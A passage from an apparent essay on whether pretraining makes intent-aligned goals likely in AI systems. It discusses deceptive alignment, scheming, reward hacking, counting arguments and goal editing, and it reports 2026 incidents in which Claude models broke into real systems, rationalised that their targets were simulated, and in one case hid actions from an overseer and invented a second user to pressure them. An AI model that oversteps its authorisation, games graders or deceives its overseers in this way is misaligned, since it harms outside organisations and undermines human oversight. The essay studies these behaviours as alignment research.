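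Too little shaping leads to the problem Byrnes calls concept extrapolation. A concept such as helpfulness is a loose bundle of associations, which can conflict in new situations. For example, it may be unclear whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith is helpful. A person who wonders about this consults their own feelings about the case repeatedly until they reach a view. An AI with a fixed desire for helpfulness has only the associations to go on, and might settle the question almost at random. Byrnes thinks we underestimate this danger because "flourishing" and "helpfulness" partly mean "good" to us. When we apply them to a strange case, we are asking what we think is good, so the concepts seem to extend well.

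Commenters answered that current language models already extend human moral judgements to unfamiliar cases rather well. Byrnes agreed that today's models are basically fine, which he attributed mostly to their imitation of human text. But he expected reinforcement learning to matter more in future, and a later kind of AI not to use imitation at all.

Intent seems a better target than flourishing in this respect. An agent that wants what its designers want does not have to settle the case of the fundamentalist alone, because it can ask people who have the feelings that Byrnes says it lacks. It must still extrapolate to some extent, because what counts as *wanting* can also be unclear. Designers may want one thing before the agent explains the options and another afterwards. If either counts as what they want, an agent that is good at explaining can choose the answer. This is Demski's problem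 of manipulation, and asking more questions does not remove it, because the agent could manipulate people through the way it asks.

### Attempts on small agents

Researchers have tried editing goals in much simpler systems. Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy*, studied a simulated mouse that had learned to look for cheese. They found parts of its network that tracked where the cheese was, and they could often send the mouse somewhere else by changing an activation in those parts. The mouse was hardest to send to places far from the path to the top-right corner.

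This may not have changed what the mouse wanted. If the activation represented the cheese's position, the edit could have given the mouse a false belief about where the cheese was, and it would have gone there while its desire stayed the same. The same doubt applies to language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model agent that had to move across a grid towards a goal while ignoring objects that resembled goals. From the agent's activations, the researchers recovered rough maps of where it and the goal were, along with information about the moves it seemed to be planning. The maps were imperfect, but many of the agent's apparent mistakes made sense given the errors in its map. Finding such a map is progress towards locating a goal inside a network, but moving the goal on the map would give the agent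 a false belief about the goal's position rather than a new goal.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) comes closer to changing a desire. It describes training a small agent further while letting only a few of its weights change, which revealed small sets of weights that determine which rewards the agent pursues. Editing these weights would change the agent's goal rather than its belief about where the goal is. The post also discusses an agent that other researchers had found to plan many moves ahead by working forwards and backwards at once. That looks like the search process Wentworth hoped for, but the agent's environment made retargeting infeasible.

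None of these experiments connected a concept of intent to a goal. Kwon's steering made a language model act on what a sender wanted, but only while the researcher was adding the direction to its activations. Experiments on small agents also don't test the objections that worried Byrnes and Soares, which concern systems that reflect on their goals and face situations unlike anything in training.

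### Assigned functions and Swampman

Suppose an engineer connects a network's concept of intent to its plans, and the network then writes honest code. On Dretske's theory, it is doubtful that the network wants what its designers intend, because the case looks like that of the thermostat, whose function comes from its engineer. The structuring cause of the network's behaviour is likewise the engineer's belief about what certain activations indicate. An edited goal would apparently have only a function that someone else gave it, as a hammer has the purpose of driving nails.

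Turner's method gives a different answer. The designers choose the rewards, but an experimenter also chose the rat's rewards, and the recruitment still happened through the rat's own learning. So if one company trained a network and another edited a copy until its weights were identical, the first network might want what its designers intend while the second only served their purposes, even though both would always write the same code.

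Philosophers test theories of this kind with Swampman, a physical duplicate of a person that forms by chance from the matter in a swamp. He talks and seems to think, but nothing has ever selected his brain states for anything. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski (2025) distinguishes two ways in which a state could count as optimised to reflect the world. Either something actually optimised it, which isn't true of Swampman's thoughts, or it has the structure we would expect if something had, which is true of them. But if structure is enough, gas particles that happen to spell "1+1=2" for an instant also mean something. Demski treats this more as a choice about which cases we want to count than as a dilemma.

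Demski reports that David Papineau replies to the Swampman example by comparing a theory of content to the theory that water is H2O. The water theory only has to be true of the actual world, so an imaginary liquid that behaves like water does not refute it. On this view, we can ignore Swampman because he would take a miracle. But a company with good enough tools could produce an edited network, so anyone who holds that history determines content has to address that case.

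They can explain more about the edited network than about Swampman, because the network has a past. If its concept of intent already had its content after pretraining, the engineer has only given that concept a new use. Demski also suggests that Swampman's thoughts could quickly acquire a history, as his brain began to correct them against what he saw. The thoughts of an edited agent that kept learning might acquire one in the same way. If its new goal kept influencing its behaviour because acting on that goal worked, learning would maintain a connection that an engineer had made. An agent whose weights never changed again would not gain a function in this way.

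Demski thinks the contrast between original and borrowed purposes is mostly a distraction, since evolution produced the engineers too. A commenter on the post drew a more useful distinction. Content is *original* if nobody else's thoughts brought it about, and *intrinsic* if it does not depend on anyone's interpretation. A goal that an engineer installs is not original, but it could still be intrinsic, because once the connection exists, the network acts on it whether or not anyone interprets it. James Diacoumis, whose objection prompted Demski's post, would accept something similar. On his view, content requires one mechanism that produces a state and another that uses it. Swampman has both mechanisms, unlike the gas. The edited network also has both, in the layers that work out what people want and those that write the code.

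Diacoumis's view also explains mistakes better. Suppose the engineer meant to install a concern for what people want, but picked the activations that represent people *saying* what they want. If the engineer's purpose determined the content, the agent would have an intent-aligned goal and would constantly misjudge how to achieve it. If the content comes from what the state tracked in pretraining and how the network now uses it, the agent wants people to say certain words. Only the second description would help the company predict what the agent does next.

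## Whether pretraining makes intent-aligned goals easy to reach

Nobody has yet installed a concept of intent by hand as the goal of a large model, so a model's goal still depends on ordinary fine-tuning. According to premise 4, fine-tuning will probably produce an intent-aligned goal, because pretraining has already supplied the concept. But even if training could easily reach that goal, it might reach a different one more easily.

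### Reusing a concept the network already has

Building a concept of intent from scratch would take many small changes to the network, and the early ones might not improve the reward. If the concept already exists, training only has to strengthen its connection to the layers that choose actions, and even a slightly stronger connection can improve the reward.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) uses CoinRun to show how this could lead to what Hubinger and his colleagues had called corrigible alignment. The agent begins with a crude coin detector that guides its movements. As the agent learns more about the world, its general knowledge comes to include a better account of what training rewards than the detector provides. Using that knowledge to choose actions then earns more reward, so training strengthens the connection between the two, and the detector loses influence.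 Hubinger expected general knowledge to become the better guide in this way because companies used far more computation for pretraining than for fine-tuning.

Hubinger also uses an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, and follows it only to stay out of hell. An intent-aligned agent resembles Luther, because its goal is only a pointer to what its designers want.

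The pointer still has to pick out the right target. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but it may follow a person who was there when it hatched. Similarly, a coding agent might learn to follow the instructions in the latest message, or those of the head of the company. Either goal would earn the reward on most tasks. Training can correct the pointer only on tasks where the difference lowers the reward, and Hubinger expected this to take many steps, each with a smaller benefit than the last.

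Training could reuse other concepts just as easily as the concept of intent, which is a larger problem than explaining how such reuse would work. A network trained on much of the internet also learns the concepts of passing a test, pleasing a rater and earning a reward. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that systems with good and bad motives alike will need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. One motive can therefore be simpler than another only in how it uses these concepts. If so, pretraining removes an obstacle to an intent-aligned goal without giving that goal an advantage over other goals.

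Hubinger doubted that a network would come to care about reward itself, because reward is awkward to specify. It could be a mathematical function or a value stored in certain transistors, whereas a goal about people would use concepts the network already relies on. That argument is less reassuring for a coding agent, because "make the tests pass" is a very simple goal and the agent can often open the test files. Wanting reward, or something close to it, may be simple too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that such a goal applies in every context and doesn't require the system to keep working out how behaving well now will serve a distant aim.

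Training has already led at least one model to act on a rival concept. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested could distinguish what the leadership wanted from what the grader would reward, and mostly acted on what the grader would reward. The text a network is trained on may also affect which concepts are easily available to it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on text containing varying amounts of discussion of aligned and misaligned AI, and found that such discussion contributes to misalignment. Pretraining may therefore favour whatever kind of AI the text makes familiar. That would not support premise 4 as it stands, but companies could then make the premise truer by changing the text.

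### What the network learns first

Another argument for premise 4 depends on the order in which a network learns things. An agent can pretend to be aligned only if it has a goal that extends beyond the current task, understands what its trainers want and knows that it is in training. Pretraining can teach a network what its trainers want without giving it long-term goals, because such goals do little to help it predict text. When fine-tuning starts to give the network goals, it already has a concept of what its trainers want, which can become one of those goals.

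The concept does not have to be accurate for this to work. Suppose an agent's goal is to follow instructions within certain ethical limits, and it misunderstands some of the limits. It cannot be hiding a different goal, because as far as it knows it is doing what its trainers want. When the misunderstanding lowers its reward, training will tend to correct the concept. Suppose another agent has the same flawed concept but wants paperclips. If it cares about the future and understands its situation, it can immediately start pretending to share its trainers' goal. Training will then improve its knowledge of what the trainers want without changing its desire for paperclips.

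This is a reasonable argument against deception, but it gives less support to the idea that the network will adopt its designers' intent as its goal. The concept that best fits the rewards is the concept of *what gets rewarded*. Human raters have biases, some of them predictable, and a network may know a lot about them before fine-tuning begins. It could then adopt the goal of getting high ratings as early as the goal of doing what its designers want. An agent that wanted high ratings might mislead its raters without any long-term plan.

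The order may also be different in practice, because a system could know that it is in training while its goals are still forming. Hubinger notes that language models have to learn how training works to predict papers about machine learning, though knowing this is not the same as knowing that one is in training. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can now tell when people are testing them and adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. Carlsmith also expects companies to have incentives to train systems to pursue goals over long periods.

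Hubinger thinks that from this point deception may be the easier route. Training could leave the CoinRun agent's crude liking for coins unchanged, except that the agent would also care about coins in the distant future. It would then work out that it should please its trainers now and collect coins later. If it learned that the trainers wanted something slightly different, it would adjust immediately, with no further training. But the duckling might learn that it was supposed to follow its mother and still follow the person, because its goal is fixed on the first thing it saw.

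However, training can take this route only if the small steps along it increase reward. Extending a goal slightly further into the future does not increase reward if the goal is still too short-term to justify pretending, and may even reduce it. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about whether training could gradually turn an honest system into a scheming one. He also points out that training may keep changing a system's goals after it starts to pretend, which would make pretending a poor way to protect them.

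All of this assumes that the order of events in training affects the final result. Hubinger gives evidence on both sides. When researchers fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data, some behaved very differently on new tasks, which suggests that early accidents can matter. But in experiments on grokking, a network that for a long time had apparently learned nothing useful about arithmetic eventually found the exact rule. If most training is like grokking, a concept's head start will not last. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards that view.

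### Using human values to predict flawed data

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* describes another route, in which poor data helps. Any data that designers collect about what people want is only a proxy, since it also reflects how they collected it. With enough good data, a network could learn the collection process. But if the data is noisy, the network may do nearly as well by using its existing model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy".

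For example, suppose human raters score the coding agent's programs. The designers want the agent to admit any known limitation, but the raters give lower scores when it does, which affects 2% of tasks. In 100 tasks, an agent that did what its designers wanted would get about two unexpectedly low scores, which could easily be due to careless marking. In 100,000 tasks, it would get about 2,000, all for the same reason, and training could strengthen a concept of what the raters dislike.

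Wentworth's route therefore needs data good enough to show that the concept of values is useful, but too poor to reveal how the collection process differs from that concept. Wentworth called this range a window and warned that it may not exist. He thought most objectives people use in practice would fall outside it, since even a little data would separate them from human values. Developers might still find it by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to do what people want.

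Trial and error introduces another proxy, because a system can seem to do what people want without doing it. Wentworth expected this to be the main way alignment by default would fail. He put the chance that pretraining leaves a simple embedding of human values at about 70%, and the chance that alignment by default works if it does at 10–20%, which makes the combined chance 7–14%. His post did the most to describe alignment by default, but in it he gave the whole path only about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

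These figures are from 2020 and concern human values, so they do not carry over directly to intent. An agent may find intent easier to represent, and its instructions can refer to intent explicitly. But the window looks narrower for today's coding agents, because automatic tests give consistent results over very large numbers of tasks. Along with the concept of values, pretraining also gives a network a good model of the collection process, including how tests and raters tend to behave, so the network might not need 2,000 examples to learn that raters dislike admitted limitations.

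Wentworth nevertheless thought the route worth taking seriously because, if it worked, the system would pursue a basically correct model of human values, whereas many other methods produce only an approximation. That difference could matter a great deal if AI systems design their successors. A system that tries to look like it is doing what people want would design a successor that is even better at fooling them.

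### Flawed rewards and unfinished training

When rewards contain errors, some other goal will earn more than doing what the designers want, and in the earlier worked example that goal eventually came to control the system's behaviour. But companies stop training before their systems earn every possible reward. If a model never happens to try a particular cheat, its behaviour stays closer to what it learned in pretraining.

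Companies also make their intentions prominent by writing documents that explain how a model should behave, training it on them, and beginning many tasks with further instructions. A model that keeps reading about what its designers want may be more likely to form a goal around that than around a grader it has to infer. Redwood Research thinks techniques such as inoculation prompting, in which the instructions permit cheating, can also make aligned motives earn nearly as much reward as any others.

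This is probably the best argument for premise 4, but it depends on how intensively companies train their models. Longer reinforcement learning gives a model more chances to find ways to cheat, and harder tasks make errors in the rewards harder for people to find. Redwood Research describes a scenario in which a company's tests keep revealing misbehaviour while its competitors advance. The company can release the model anyway, fall behind, or train the model until the warning signs disappear. The last option might only produce a model whose main goal is to be released.

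### Counting the possible goals

Some researchers think an intent-aligned goal is unlikely simply because so many other goals would produce the same behaviour in training. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this reasoning. If the space we are drawing from contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Hubinger's version compares these goals to different motives for obeying God. There is only one Christ, because only one set of values is exactly the same as God's. There are several Luthers, because one can point to the Bible in different ways. There are any number of Pascals, because a person who obeys out of fear of hell can care about anything else.

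Hubinger also makes the argument in terms of simplicity. He imagines a system as a world model, a planning method and a goal. Any capable system needs roughly the same world model and planning method, so systems differ in complexity mostly because of their goals. A goal that spells out everything the designers want gets longer as their wishes get more complicated. A pointer to their wishes is shorter, but it still has to specify where to find them. A goal such as "have as many gold coins as possible in the long run" is equally short whatever the designers want. Its disadvantage is that it makes the system slower, because the system has to keep working out that pleasing its trainers will eventually bring it coins.

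Carlsmith suspects that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. He still gives weight to the number of possible goals, and estimates about a 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human system, trained by the methods standard in 2023, would be performing well in training in substantial part to gain power later. For this estimate, he assumes that the system pursues its goals coherently and understands its situation.

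Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary machine learning. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million. Learning the right answers to 992 problems leaves almost all the ways to get the other problems wrong. A simple count would therefore imply that the network should fail on new problems, but trained networks do generalise.

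Training can produce good solutions even when bad ones are available. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately looked for versions of a classifier that did almost perfectly on the training data but no better than chance on new data. They found many, often with weights close to those of the normally trained version, which scored 98.5% on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is not a random draw from the networks that fit the data. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

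Commenters on their essay answered that possibilities should not all count equally. Far more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple rule such as addition than produce any particular list of wrong answers, so a *weighted* count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. One commenter argued that a weighted count of goals does not favour the ones we want, because a system that understands its situation can give the right answers in training whatever its long-term goal is, so the training data would not rule out any goal, however strange. The commenters' reply seems logically right, but it only moves the disagreement to how much weight each goal should get, which nobody knows how to calculate.

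Pretraining presumably makes a goal built from a ready-made human concept much more likely than one picked at random from everything a mind could want. This considerably weakens the argument that intent-aligned goals are unlikely because so many other goals are possible. But passing tests and pleasing raters are also human concepts, so pretraining favours them as much as it favours doing what the designers intend. The closest rivals to an intent-aligned goal are therefore probably a few familiar concepts that usually accompany reward, and the number of stranger goals makes little difference.

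Belrose and Pope's reply does not help against these familiar rivals. It relies on networks' tendency to learn the real pattern in their training data. If an agent earns rewards for satisfying wrong tests, the real pattern is that satisfying the tests earns rewards. A network that learns addition from 992 examples might learn this pattern just as well. The estimates of 25% and 0.1% cannot be turned into estimates for premise 4 because both are about scheming, and an agent that never schemes may still want only to pass tests.

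### How models behaved in 2026

Some evidence about current models comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Nobody at Anthropic wanted the break-ins. The models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been assigned, and Anthropic found no sign that they had any other goal.

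That is reassuring about scheming but less so about intent. Anthropic identified recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Claude Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Making the truth clearer within the original run did little to change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

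This does not quite fit either of the earlier agents, one mistaken about what its designers want and the other indifferent to it. Unambiguous evidence should not have stopped Mythos 5 if it was indifferent, and it should have drawn the same conclusion as its copies if it was only mistaken. Perhaps its concept of what people wanted had some influence, but its drive to finish the task affected its judgement of the facts. The concept could then have been accurate and still have failed to restrain the model, because the model applied it to a false picture of its situation. Anthropic had said in July that the models apparently believed their targets were part of the exercise, but it later regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote.

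Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An intent-aligned but careless agent would behave roughly this way, but so would a model that had only learned to respond to signs of authorisation.

Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. It also found that adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Further training can apparently make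 this fault less common, but having the right concepts was not enough to produce the intended behaviour.

The assessment did not cover a fifth incident, which AISI reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in that test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Christiano used what appears to be the same incident as an example in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. In his account, as reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the model hid what it had done from a person who was blocking it, and invented a second user to pressure them. This required a fairly good idea of what the person wanted and would object to, which the model, like the con artist, used to overcome their resistance.

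According to Field, the broader warning is that AI systems learn to get high scores rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The warning came from Christiano, who defined intent alignment and helped invent the method of training models on human ratings. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and that if development continues as fast as possible the chance is "something like a coin flip". That figure also depends on how quickly AI improves and how governments respond, so it is not an estimate of how often training produces the wrong goal.

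Another of Christiano's judgements is more directly relevant to premise 4. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises him as expecting better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. These views are compatible because better grading brings rewards closer to what people want while they can still recognise bad work, but once they cannot, even careful graders will reward some work that only looks right.

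These incidents show that capable models can know what people want and act against it, but not how often they do. Anthropic found its four cases by searching very large numbers of transcripts. The models were attempting security exercises without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. We also don't know how many flawed rewards the models received in training. Someone who accepts premise 4 could therefore blame the rewards for these incidents and still hold that pretraining favours intent-aligned goals.

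### Evidence that would settle more

A more direct test would remove the flawed rewards. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of one pretrained network on tasks whose tests are all correct, so that training rewards following intent and passing tests equally. They would then give the copies tasks with incorrect tests and no further rewards. If most copies wrote honest code and explained the problem, pretraining would seem to favour intent when the rewards favour neither goal. If most added the line about 7, believers in premise 4 could no longer blame flawed rewards.

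The researchers could then make 1%, 5% or 10% of the tests wrong and see how long honest behaviour lasts. Sceptics should become more hopeful if it survives long training with a realistic number of errors, especially if the agents have tried the cheats and found that they earn more reward. If a few errors make cheating spread quickly, an early advantage for intent would have little practical value.

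Changing the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did, would test the argument about reuse more directly. One network could be pretrained on many descriptions of assistants that try to work out what their designers want, and another on descriptions of assistants that study their graders. If identical fine-tuning then gave the two networks different goals, the concepts they learned in pretraining would explain the difference. If both networks ended up seeking the grader's approval, the rewards would matter more than the pretraining text.

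None of these tests would rule out an agent that behaved well only because it expected to gain by it. Redwood Research suggests using "honest tests" to detect such an agent, in which developers really give a system control of its own reward inside an isolated computer. A system that cares only about its current reward should set it to the maximum. But it may not believe the offer, particularly if developers have trained earlier versions to behave well in such tests. A system that wants above all to be released would leave the reward alone, as an intent-aligned one presumably would, so researchers would need evidence from inside the network to tell those two apart.
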